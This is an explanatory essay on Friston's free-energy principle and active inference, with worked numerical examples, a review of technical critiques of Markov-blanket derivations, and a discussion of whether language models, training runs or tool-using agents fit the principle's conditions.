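# The free-energy principle applied to artificial agents: description, design and measures of internal coherence

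## What do the free-energy principle and active inference say?

The free-energy principle is the claim that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings for some time, such as a cell or an animal, behaves as though it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the 2000s as a theory of the brain, and he and his collaborators later extended it to physical systems in general. Active inference is the theory of perception, learning and action built on the principle, together with a family of algorithms for simulating or building agents. Both rest on variational free energy, a number that measures how badly an agent's current beliefs and observations fit its model of the world. Some researchers now use the two to design artificial agents. Others propose them as a description of trained networks such as language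 models, or as a way to measure an agent's internal coherence. Judging these uses requires knowing what variational free energy is, and defining it takes only elementary probability.

### Surprise and the bound on it

An agent receives observations, o, and has to work out the hidden state of the world, s, that caused them. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) uses the example of a farmer who sees the crop (o) and wants to know the quality of the soil (s). The farmer's generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o,s) over crops and soils. It is the product of a prior p(s), the probability of each kind of soil before the harvest, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each crop on each kind of soil. The model is generative in the sense that it can be used to simulate harvests.

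Summing the joint distribution over all hidden states gives p(o), the probability that the model assigns to the observation. The surprise of the observation is −ln p(o), measured in nats. It is zero when p(o) is 1 and grows as the observation becomes less probable. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer the word "surprisal" because the quantity is not a feeling. Their example is a fish out of water, which is an improbable event for a fish and one it cannot survive for long. The principle links surprise to survival in this way, since an organism that lasts must, on average, keep its surprise low.

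Bayes' rule gives the ideal inference, the exact posterior p(s|o) = p(o,s)/p(o). Computing the denominator, p(o), requires a sum over every possible hidden state, and the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of hidden variables. Variational inference avoids this sum by approximating the posterior. The agent holds an approximate posterior q(s) from a manageable family, such as bell curves or distributions that treat the hidden variables as independent, and adjusts it until it is as close to the exact posterior as the family allows. This literature calls q the agent's "belief", and Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) specify in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that they use the word to mean only a probability distribution.

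"Close" here means a small KL divergence. For two distributions q and r over the same states,

KL(q ‖ r) = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / r(s) )

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, interprets this as the average extra surprise of an observer who believes samples come from r when they really come from q. It is never negative, it is zero only when q and r are the same, and swapping them changes its value.

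The agent cannot compute its divergence from the exact posterior directly, because the exact posterior is the very thing it lacks. Substituting p(o,s)/p(o) for p(s|o) gets round this:

KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] + ln p(o)

E_q stands for the average under q, and ln p(o) can leave the average because it does not depend on s. The average that remains is the variational free energy, F. Moving ln p(o) to the other side gives the identity on which the whole subject rests:

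F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Since the KL divergence cannot be negative, F is an upper bound on the surprise, −ln p(o), and equals it exactly when q is the exact posterior. The surprise does not depend on q, so any change in q that lowers F reduces the KL divergence from the exact posterior by the same amount. The middle expression contains only q and the joint distribution, both of which the agent has, so the agent can improve q without knowing the exact posterior. Machine-learning researchers call −F the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO.

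### The farmer's numbers

Suppose the soil is either rich or poor, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. A heavy crop has probability 0.9 on rich soil and 0.2 on poor soil. The farmer brings in a heavy crop. The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for rich soil and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for poor soil. They add up to p(o) = 0.55, so the surprise is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats.

A farmer who has not yet drawn any conclusion still believes (0.5, 0.5). The free energy of that belief is

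F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.10) = 0.857

The exact posterior is 0.45/0.55 = 0.818 for rich soil and 0.182 for poor soil. With that belief, F falls to 0.598, which equals the surprise. If the farmer instead becomes nearly certain that the soil is rich, F rises again.

| Belief (rich, poor) | KL divergence from the exact posterior | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2596 | 0.5978 | 0.8574 |
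| (0.818, 0.182) | 0 | 0.5978 | 0.5978 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.1597 | 0.5978 | 0.7575 |

A second way of splitting F shows more clearly why the overconfident belief does badly. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write F as inaccuracy plus complexity. Inaccuracy is how surprising the crop would be to someone who knew the soil, averaged over the possible soils according to how strongly the farmer believes in each. Complexity is the KL divergence of the farmer's belief from the prior, a measure of how far the belief has moved. The undecided farmer still holds the prior, so all of the 0.857 is inaccuracy. Moving to the exact posterior adds 0.22 of complexity and cuts inaccuracy by 0.48. Going on to 0.99 would cut inaccuracy further, to 0.12, but it would raise complexity by more, to 0.64, so F would go up.

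### Revising beliefs and acting

Once the farmer holds the exact posterior, further inference cannot lower F. The remaining F is surprise, which depends on the observation, so the farmer has to act to get a different observation and lower F further. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, built their theory on these two ways to lower F. A system can change the distribution it encodes, which is perception, or change how it samples its environment, which is action.

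A case with temperatures shows how they work together. Buckley and colleagues derive what becomes of F when every distribution is a sharply peaked bell curve. Up to constants, it is a sum of squared prediction errors, each divided by twice its variance, so that an error counts for less where the model expects more noise. Take an animal whose model puts its body temperature at 37°C while its sensors read 34°C, with both variances equal to 1. If m is the animal's estimate of its temperature, then

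F = ½(34 − m)² + ½(m − 37)²

With the estimate still at 37, F is 4.5. Perception can reduce F to 2.25 by shifting the estimate to 35.5. It can't reduce F further, because 2.25 is the surprise of a reading of 34 under this model (constants aside). If the animal warms itself until its sensors read 37, F falls to zero.

The expectation of 37°C serves as a goal. In Levine's phrase, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". This removes the need for a separate notion of a goal, but the model must then contain the right expectations. An animal that expected 20°C would cool itself just as diligently. Buckley and colleagues point out that the account assumes the built-in expectations are good for the organism, perhaps because evolution put them there.

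Learning also lowers free energy, but more slowly, by changing the parameters of the generative model. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists learning alongside perception and action as part of the current theory. Plans require a different score because the agent has not yet made the observations they will lead to. Active inference gives each plan an expected free energy, summed over future time steps. This is lower the more information the plan is expected to provide and the better its expected outcomes fit the agent's preferences.

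### The principle, the theory and the free energy of physics

Friston and colleagues ask what things must do, given that they exist, whereas many theories in biology are about what things must do in order to exist. Their answer applies to systems that have a lasting statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, and meet some further formal conditions. They compare the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. They do not offer it as a falsifiable theory of how things behave, and they doubt that it is of much use alone, just as the principle of least action "does not tell you how to throw a ball". In an interview with Lu (2024), in *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle*, Friston suggested that anything with persistent characteristics "can be described as self-evidencing", meaning that it gathers evidence for its own model of the world. This is the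 same as keeping surprise low, because p(o) is what statisticians call the evidence for a model.

Active inference requires more specific assumptions than the free-energy principle. A researcher has to write down a particular generative model, with its hidden states, likelihoods and preferences, and choose an algorithm that lowers F. The resulting simulation may behave differently from the animal or machine it models. Friston and colleagues accept that a specific generative model is a specific, falsifiable theory. If the model fails, that is evidence against the model but not against the principle, so an active-inference agent's success on a task isn't evidence for the principle either.

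Thermodynamic free energy is a different quantity, E − TS, or energy minus temperature times entropy. It gives the most work that one can extract from a system at constant temperature and volume. Variational free energy has the same form if one calls −ln p(o,s) an "energy", since F is then the average energy minus the entropy of q; for the undecided farmer, 1.55 − 0.69 = 0.86. The similarity is mostly formal. The entropy in F is the spread of a belief about the outside world, and Friston and colleagues note that lowering F raises this entropy while usually reducing the entropy of the system's own internal states. Buckley and colleagues stress that F is not a directly measurable physical quantity, because its value depends on which probability distributions one takes the system's variables to encode. Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers use another free energy, which weighs expected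 utility against the effort of deliberation. Gottwald and Braun distinguish it from variational free energy because it addresses a different problem.

### From Helmholtz to Friston

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, proposed that perception is an unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. He also introduced the thermodynamic concept of free energy, but he never connected the two ideas. Gottwald and Braun trace the connection to machine learning. Hinton and van Camp introduced variational Bayesian inference in 1993, and Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel then built the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns by lowering variational free energy. One of its pathways infers hidden causes from inputs, and another generates inputs from causes. Friston brought the idea into neuroscience, first to interpret the responses of the cortex, and extended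 it to action in a 2006 paper with Kilner and Harrison. His review *The free-energy principle* (2010) argued that the leading general theories of the brain all optimise one quantity, called value in some and, with the sign reversed, surprise in others. According to *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, much of the appeal was that a single quantity could cover staying alive, perceiving and acting, for which biologists and engineers had separate theories.

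### Three claims that sound alike

The sentence "this network minimises free energy" can mean that an observer can describe the network as minimising a free energy F (the description claim), that its makers trained it to minimise an F (the training claim), or that it computes an F internally as it runs (the computation claim). Each claim needs its own evidence.

The free-energy principle makes the description claim, which is about the fit between a system's behaviour and an observer's generative model. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024) say explicitly that a thing can conform to the principle without literally performing inference, and they call the inferential reading "a useful explanatory fiction". They were answering critics who accuse the theory of mistaking the map for the territory,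 that is, of taking a feature of the scientist's model for a feature of the thing. An earlier reply, *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022), had argued that this charge is itself a mistake, since the principle only maps the part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map. That defence seems fair, but it works by claiming less. It defends the description claim and gives no support to the computation claim. Gottwald and Braun give a further reason for modesty, which is that one could design many other error measures with the same minimum as F. The fact that a belief minimises F therefore does not show that F has any special part in producing it.

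One can check the claim that a system was trained to minimize F by looking at the record of its training, to see whether the objective used to adjust its parameters has the form of F. The claim is true of the Helmholtz machine but not of a bacterium, because nobody trained the bacterium, however accurately it can be described as minimizing F.

To check the computation claim, one has to examine the system's internal variables. Some of them must represent q and change as lowering F requires while the system is running. Gottwald and Braun make the same distinction between "as if" readings of a model, which only describe behaviour, and process readings, on which the agent reasons by carrying out the steps of the procedure. One can be sympathetic to the principle without accepting a process reading. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that the principle is conceptually independent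 of Helmholtz's picture of perception as inference, and that an organism's dynamic coupling with its environment can explain how the principle applies to it.

The farmer example shows that one of these claims can hold without another. Suppose the farmer stops reasoning about soil and instead consults a chart that lists "rich, 82 per cent" next to "heavy crop". The answers on the chart minimise F, so the description claim holds, but nobody who reads the chart computes a free energy. If a statistician first arrived at the 82 per cent by lowering F step by step, the training claim holds as well, but reading the chart still involves no such computation. A neighbour who learned the method from a book and works through the sums afresh after every harvest satisfies the computation claim, even though nobody trained her on an F.

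## What must be true of a system for the principle to describe it?

The free-energy principle is supposed to establish the description claim, which holds only under certain conditions. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) tried to derive the claim from the bare notion of a "thing", meaning anything whose inside an observer can separate statistically from its outside. His argument combines that separation with a kind of persistence and concludes with a statement about inference. Critics have disputed several steps, and proponents have since rebuilt part of the argument. Most of the critics addressed the older version, which concerns a system's states at a single moment and is easier to follow.

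### From noisy motion to a boundary

The derivation begins with an equation for random motion, which physicists call a Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x lists all the variables of the system and its surroundings. The flow, f, describes how fast and in what direction they tend to move from each point, and ω is random noise. The equation has no terms specific to life, brains or learning.

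An observer then sorts the variables into four groups. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a bacterium. Its internal states, μ, are the processes inside the cell. The external states, η, belong to the medium around it and are hidden causes, as the soil was for the farmer. The sensory states (the membrane) and the active states (filaments that move the cell) together make up the blanket, b, between them. Internal and external states may influence each other only through the blanket, so external states do not act directly on internal or active states, and internal states do not act directly on external or sensory ones.

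The blanket must also be a Markov blanket, which is a statistical condition:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. Inside and outside can still be correlated, as long as the blanket accounts for all the correlation.

### Steady state and the synchronisation map

The next requirement is a steady state, in which the probability distribution over x no longer changes. The variables themselves keep moving, much as the water in a fountain moves while the fountain keeps its shape. At steady state one can split the flow into two parts. When the coefficients are constant,

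f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x), with ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

ℑ is the surprise of a state under the steady-state distribution, and ∇ℑ is its slope. The part with Γ, which reflects the strength of the noise, moves the system downhill towards more probable states. The part with Q, known as solenoidal flow, moves the system along paths of constant surprise and keeps it out of equilibrium. The downhill part needs no inference. A marble in a bowl also moves towards its more probable positions, because the slope returns it towards the bottom whenever noise pushes it away.

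Da Costa and colleagues get from here to beliefs by comparing averages. Each blanket state b determines an average internal state, E[μ|b], and an average external state, E[η|b]. The synchronisation map is the function that turns the first average into the second. It exists when any two blanket states that share an average internal state also share an average external state. If it exists, an observer can assign each internal state a belief in the form of a bell curve over external states. The curve is centred on the external state that the map gives for that internal state, and it is as wide as the exact posterior.

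The generative model in this construction is the steady-state distribution. The system need not contain a model of anything. The observer derives the model from how often the states occur together.

### A linear case

Suppose the blanket state b is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and that E[η|b] = 0.8b and E[μ|b] = 0.5b, where η is the external state and μ is the internal state. An average internal state μ then corresponds to b = 2μ, so the map to the average external state is η = 0.8 × 2μ = 1.6μ.

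| b | Average external state | Average internal state | Map's output, 1.6μ | Average internal state if E[μ\|b] = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The last column belongs to a system whose average internal state ignores the blanket. An internal average of 0 would have to stand for −0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 at once, which no function allows, so there is no map and no belief to ascribe. (If the external average were constant too, a map would exist, but it would send 0 to the same value every time.)

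A map can also fail to exist when the inside has too few dimensions. For example, a system might have two sensors and one internal variable whose average is the sum of their readings. If the outside depends on the difference between the readings, that average can't determine the state of the outside. Da Costa and colleagues show that when the inside has at least as many dimensions as the blanket and the coupling between them is random, a map exists with probability 1. In a later account, Friston and colleagues restrict the straightforward use of the principle to systems with fewer sensory states than either internal or active states.

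### What the average hides

Under this map, the belief ascribed to the average internal state for a given b equals the exact posterior. The KL divergence is then zero, and F, which here is that divergence plus the joint surprise of the blanket and internal states, is at its minimum for that b. Average internal states therefore look as if they had solved an inference problem.

Actual internal states can be far from the average. In a noisy version of the linear case, η has a variance of 0.36 and μ a variance of 0.75 for a fixed b. When b = 1, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.8. If the internal state is 0.9 instead of its average of 0.5, the ascribed belief has a mean of 1.44, and its divergence from the posterior is 0.57 nats. Averaged over all the fluctuations, the divergence is 2.67 nats. A belief of the same width fixed at zero would do better, with a divergence of 0.89 nats. If the internal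 variance were only 0.01, the average divergence would fall to 0.04 nats. The conditions of the derivation hold equally well in the noisy and the quiet system, so meeting them does not determine how closely a system's moment-to-moment "beliefs" match the exact posterior.

Da Costa and colleagues also simulated what happens after a disturbance by starting systems in improbable blanket states and tracking F as the systems relaxed. Averaged over many runs, F fell almost steadily, though it sometimes rose in single runs. The researchers warn that even the average can rise for a while when solenoidal flow dominates. They attribute the overall decline to probable states having low free energy. By the same reasoning, the average active states look as if they steer the system back to its typical condition. The researchers interpret that condition as the agent's preferences, so "preferences" here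 means whatever the system usually does.

Friston and colleagues point out that one could swap the labels "inside" and "outside" and describe external states as tracking internal ones. The medium would then infer the bacterium. This is not a problem if inference is a way of describing coupled systems, but anyone who takes the inference literally has to explain why only one side is doing it.

### Where the original proof failed

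In 2013 Friston assumed that if inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, the variables between them form a Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables, one for each group, and no direct influence between inside and outside. At steady state, inside and outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 after conditioning on the blanket. Conversely, Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which internal and external states influence each other directly and the blanket condition still holds exactly.

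*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the mistaken intuition to networks without loops, where a simple rule applied to the connections identifies the blanket. Perception and action form a loop, and in a loop the past matters. For example, a squirrel that has buried a nut remembers the place. That memory contains information about the outside that the squirrel's present sensations and movements may not, so an observer can learn more about the outside by looking inside the squirrel. The blanket condition fails at that moment because the squirrel has a useful memory.

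Biehl and colleagues also disputed the step from having a Markov blanket to performing inference. According to Friston's original "free energy lemma", the flow of internal and active states can always be rewritten as a descent on F, with the internal state encoding the belief. They constructed systems for which no such rewriting exists, and showed that even when one does, the belief can be arbitrarily far from the exact posterior. The original argument inferred that the KL divergence was zero because its gradient was zero, but a function can have zero gradient where its value is not zero.

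Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an early draft of the critique. They accepted that the two conditions are independent and that early papers had not made clear that the principle needs both. They also restricted the solenoidal flow so that it may not couple internal or active states to external or sensory ones, though it may still couple internal to active states, as in the pacemakers that drive breathing. They argued that the counterexamples fall outside this form and so leave the principle intact, but this reply narrows the range of systems the principle covers. The restriction may also be too weak, because according to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the lemma as then stated appears to rule out all solenoidal coupling between the groups of states, including between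 internal and active states.

Newer versions tie the belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, as in the linear case. Biehl and colleagues agree that this avoids their counterexamples, but they point out that the quantity encoding the belief, 0.5b in the linear case, is now a function of the blanket alone. Whenever the blanket condition holds, the internal state also cannot predict the outside better than the blanket does. It is then unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside of the system rather than its surface. This seems to me the most damaging of their points for anyone who hopes to learn from the principle what a system represents, because it still applies to the newer versions.

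Biehl and colleagues criticise the claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge from the physics of any system with a boundary. They say explicitly that their critique does not apply to designers who simply build an agent to minimise free energy.

### How many systems qualify?

A theorem can be correct and still apply to very few systems. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined linear systems with noise and weak coupling, which are about the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium and be calculated exactly. They found that it is reasonable to expect a synchronisation map in some of these systems, but that the Markov blanket and the limits on solenoidal flow held only in "a very narrow space of parameters". The systems that qualified had a symmetry between perception and action that they consider highly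 unusual in living things. They expect non-linear systems to meet these conditions even less readily, because stronger interactions make inside and outside harder to separate.

They also raise an objection that would apply even to systems that qualify. Some presentations of the principle treat the average rate of change of a state as if it were the rate of change of the average state. The linear case shows the difference. The blanket passes through b = 1 sometimes while rising and sometimes while falling, and the average internal state, 0.5b, rises and falls with it. The average flow at b = 1 combines both cases into one number. A free-energy slope that matches this number gives little information about what the system will do next, because that depends on where it has just been.

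Proponents have also offered a weaker reading, in which a system behaves like a Bayesian reasoner only when its behaviour is averaged, as neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average. That may be true, but it would still be a poor guide to what one organism does, because that depends on the organism's own history.

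The published comments accept much of the criticism. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the derivations largely correct and accepts that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He denies that this is fatal and conjectures that a path-based version will recover the principle's explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misread the relationship between surprise and free energy, especially where their minima lie. This objection concerns the critics' interpretation of free energy and does not widen the narrow range of parameters in which a blanket exists.

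### Paths instead of states

The newer version replaces the state of the blanket at one moment with its whole path over some period. Da Costa (2023) writes in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* that this has become the proper way to define a boundary. Friston and colleagues show why this version is easier to satisfy. The probability of a path depends on the noise needed at each instant to produce it. If the outside and the inside never respond directly to each other, and the noise in each group is independent of the noise in the others, then this probability splits into a factor for the outside and a factor for the inside, given the blanket's path and the starting states. The proof does not assume a steady state or use the decomposition into Q and Γ.

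Biehl and colleagues' four-variable system therefore has a blanket over paths, although it lacks one over states. The squirrel's memory of the nut is also compatible with a blanket over paths. The memory came through the squirrel's senses and movements, so an observer who had the full record of those and knew the starting state would learn nothing new from the memory.

Several assumptions remain:

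- Inside and outside still may not influence each other directly, and their noise must be independent.
- The observer must either know the starting states or have grounds for treating them as independent given the blanket. Friston and colleagues get that independence from the steady state, which brings back the older conditions.
- The flow must stay fixed over the period in question. A learning system seems to break this rule, unless one counts its slowly changing parameters among its states, as they do.
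- Ascribing beliefs still requires internal states that vary with the external states they are supposed to be about.

The version for smooth noise also describes a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one instant. This works only while the series approximates the true motion. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, support the move from steady states to paths but criticise how loosely its proponents state it. The paper quotes an assumption that the flow does not change over "some relevant time interval" and objects that nobody says which intervals are relevant or how much change would count. It argues that leaving such terms undefined makes individual claims difficult or impossible to evaluate.

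The boundary condition has also become easy to meet. Two computers that interact only through a cable meet it if their noise is independent, with the complete traffic on the cable as their blanket. Because so many pairs of systems meet the condition, it cannot by itself show that either system is an agent.

Whether the older version can be recovered depends on what Da Costa calls the sparse coupling conjecture, which is that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in random systems with enough dimensions and non-linearity. He cites simulations and partial proofs in its favour, and says it always holds for a class of systems with smooth noise. Aguilera and colleagues instead expect blankets over states to become rarer as systems grow more complex. The question is open for a large non-linear machine, and neither expectation can replace measuring the machine itself.

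### A blanket in the model or in the world?

Even an exact Markov blanket might be only a feature of someone's model. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega, Dewhurst and Baltieri, 2022) distinguishes "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for inference in a network of variables. Suppose soil affects a crop, and the crop alone affects its market price. The crop is then a Markov blanket between soil and price, because anyone who knows the crop can ignore the soil when predicting the price, but it is not a physical boundary around the price. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary that marks off a thing that exists. The paper argues that the literature slides from the first kind of blanket to the second, and treats the mathematics behind the modelling tool as support for claims about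 physical boundaries.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of Markov blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and the other dynamic. It adds that one can read the whole principle instrumentally, as a modelling tool, without taking blankets to be parts of the world, and that the critics gave this reading too little consideration. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, credit the critics with exposing the danger of using the instrumental reading to justify conclusions about what exists.

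The first reply seems right about the mathematics but doesn't answer the charge, since a shared definition leaves open whether a given division of variables is a fact about the system or the observer's choice. The second does answer it, by giving up the claim about what exists. Friston himself describes blankets within blankets, from planets through cities and brains to single cells, with no privileged scale. An observer who identifies a system's boundary therefore also chooses a scale and a set of variables, and a different choice may yield a different thing with different beliefs. Whether algorithms can find such boundaries in data without being given their location is a separate, practical question.

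### Can the principle be tested?

Friston and colleagues describe the principle as "so simple that it is (almost) tautological". The near-tautology arises in the derivation because they define the ascribed belief as the exact distribution of external states given the sensory ones, which makes the KL divergence zero and F equal to surprise. Saying that the average internal states descend F then restates, in the language of inference, that the system drifts towards its probable states, which the steady state already guarantees.

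They raise this worry too, asking whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely paths of the internal and active states are the same as those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. This result is stronger than a loose analogy, and it makes the description claim precise. But it concerns only how the states move, so it does not support the computation claim.

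Friston and colleagues allow that the principle itself may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a specific class of phenomena. Experiments cannot refute a theorem, but they can show that a system does not meet the theorem's conditions, and mathematicians can find errors in the proof, as Biehl and colleagues did. Friston and colleagues accept that the rest of the testable content lies in the specific generative model.

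On its own, the claim "this machine minimises free energy" has very little content. To give it some, a researcher has to specify which of the machine's variables are internal, which form the blanket and over what period, and then check that the independence the argument needs holds. They also have to commit to a generative model before seeing how the machine behaves in new conditions.

The linear case shows why the advance commitment matters. Suppose someone reverses a sensor's wiring, so that E[η|b] becomes −0.8b, but nothing inside the machine changes and it responds to the blanket as before. Once the new statistics have settled, an observer can calculate a new map, η = −1.6μ, and the machine again appears to hold correct beliefs about its surroundings. A researcher who had committed to η = 1.6μ as the machine's own model would instead predict that the machine will act as though the outside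 had the opposite sign until it learns otherwise. The machine's behaviour after the rewiring can prove that prediction wrong.

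## Is a language model, or an agent built on one, such a system?

A language model is a neural network that takes text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers set its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, by training it on a large body of text. Anyone who claims that a language model minimises free energy has to say which variables they mean. "The language model" can mean one pass of computation from input to output, a model that keeps adding tokens to its own text, the training run that produced the weights, or a program that lets the model use tools and keep notes. The table gives one reasonable way to divide each of these into the four groups of states.

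| Candidate | Internal | Sensory | Active | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Activations inside the network | Tokens of the input | Probabilities for the next token | Whoever or whatever produced the text |
| Generation into its own context | Activations of successive passes | Tokens the user adds | Tokens the model adds | The user and the user's surroundings |
| Training run | Weights | Batches of training text | None, if developers collected the text beforehand | The people and events behind the text |
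| Agent with tools and memory | Activations and private notes | Tool results, incoming messages | Tool calls, outgoing messages | Websites, files, other programs, people |

### Four candidates

A single forward pass trivially meets the blanket condition. The weights are fixed and the calculation contains no noise, so the tokens determine the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. An observer who knows the tokens therefore learns nothing more about the text's author from the activations. A synchronisation map also exists, because even the first layer gives different texts different activations. But both conditions also hold for a network with random weights. The map would assign to that network's activations the average external state that a perfect reasoner would infer from the text, although the network has learned nothing. A steady state is undefined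 for a single pass, because it ends after one calculation and has no long-run behaviour.

To write more than one token, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If nobody else contributes, there are no external states for the blanket to separate from internal ones. If a user takes part, the user and the model influence each other only through the transcript. As long as the randomness in the sampling is independent of the user, the path-based condition then holds given the complete transcript, as it does for two computers joined by a cable.

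The observer must also know the starting states, which include the weights. Suppose a user mentions her village but not the river that runs through it. The weights may encode the river, because it appeared in the training text. An observer who doesn't already know the weights could inspect them and learn something about the user's surroundings, so the blanket fails for that observer, as it did with the squirrel's memory of the nut.

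In theory, a model that writes alone can have a steady state. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sees only the last 1,000 tokens of its text. If every token always has a probability above zero, any window of text can follow any other within 1,000 steps, and a standard theorem about random processes then guarantees exactly one steady state. The theorem doesn't establish how long the model would take to approach it. There are about 10^4,699 possible windows, and most real outputs stop within a few thousand tokens, so we can infer little about the text a model actually writes from the existence of this steady state.

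A training run looks more like the equation for random motion from which the principle starts. The weights move downhill on a measure of prediction error, and the random choice of text for each batch supplies the noise. Given the starting weights and the full sequence of batches, the later weights carry no further information about the world, so the path condition holds. But developers usually shrink the steps during the run and then stop it, so the flow changes and the weights need not settle into a steady state. There are also no active states if developers collected the text beforehand, because the weights then cannot affect the text in later batches. Reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust its weights accordingly, does have active states.

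An agent built on a language model acts, but its boundary depends on how the observer classifies its memory. Suppose the agent keeps appointments in a file that its user can also edit. If the file counts as internal, the user acts directly on an internal state, which violates the principle's conditions. If the file counts as external and each reading of it as a sensory state, this violation disappears. The choice also changes which beliefs the observer ascribes to the agent. If the file lists the wrong day for a meeting, the agent has a false belief under the first classification, whereas under the second its environment contains a misleading note. *Is the `Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports a general criticism of this kind, that Markov blankets are poorly suited to open systems with transient or porous boundaries. It is also odd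 to expect a steady state of an agent whose task is to change something, such as a program that needs repair, and whose operators shut it down when it finishes.

### The loop between acting and perceiving

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, defined the system more broadly, to include both training and use. In their account, the training text is the model's sensory input, training is its perception, and its outputs after release are its active states. These outputs affect the world when people publish them, carry out the model's plans or pick up ideas from it, and when other software takes them as input. Some of the results end up in public text that a later model may be trained on.

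Kulveit and his co-authors use this picture to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They ask the reader to imagine someone whose only experience is overhearing conversations, which switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. This listener would have to consider many possible contexts at once, and fictional worlds would seem as real as current events. A deployed model also receives its own earlier output in the same form as everyone else's words. They compare this to a person who cannot tell their own movements from outside influences, as in the psychiatric condition called delusion of control. In the table's terms, an observer can tell sensory tokens from active ones, but the model may not reliably represent the difference.

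The paper's main claim is that language models otherwise fit active inference but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the result. An animal sees its hand move at once, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new model perhaps once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly did not feed into it. The paper lists three ways the loop might close, from loosest to tightest. Developers might fail to filter a model's published outputs from the next model's training text, they might fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or they might update a model continuously as it is used. The paper adds that successive models must be similar enough for one to count as a continuation of another. This condition matters because otherwise the system that perceives the effects would not be the one that acted.

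A model that generates text already takes in each token it has produced. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the podcast host Filan asked why this does not close the loop between action and perception. Kulveit answered that it does while the model runs, but that the experience does not feed back into the weights. He compared the experience to a short-term memory that is never stored, and guessed that a model trained mostly without such a loop would have difficulty developing a deep understanding of cause and effect later.

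Two predictions follow from the paper for models whose loop closes, and one is that they will be more self-aware. The argument uses the analogy of a person who sees the world only through the feeds of dozens of security cameras. They could find themselves on the screens by looking for their own hair colour, but waving a hand would work better. Filan objected that they might also look for the desk with all the monitors on it, which requires no action. Kulveit agreed that such routes exist but said they were slower and less reliable, so the prediction is that action makes it easier for a model to come to represent itself, though it is not strictly necessary.

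The other prediction is a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier post that sets out Kulveit's ideas, gives an example. A model finds a good explanation of a mathematical formula, many users learn the explanation, and it spreads into papers and blogs. The next round of training then strengthens whatever computation produces that explanation. The post labels both predictions speculative and says the process doesn't require the model to want anything.

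A small calculation shows how text can drift in this way. Suppose that 60 per cent of the texts on a topic use phrase A and the rest use phrase B. A model trained on them exaggerates the difference and uses A 69 per cent of the time. If the model writes a fifth of the next body of text and people write the rest in the existing proportions, A's share rises to 62 per cent. After another round with the same kind of exaggeration, it reaches 64 per cent. The text is then easier to predict, because the lowest average surprise that any model could achieve has fallen from 0.673 to 0.654 nats per phrase. If the model instead used each phrase as often as it had read it, the proportions would stay the same on average.

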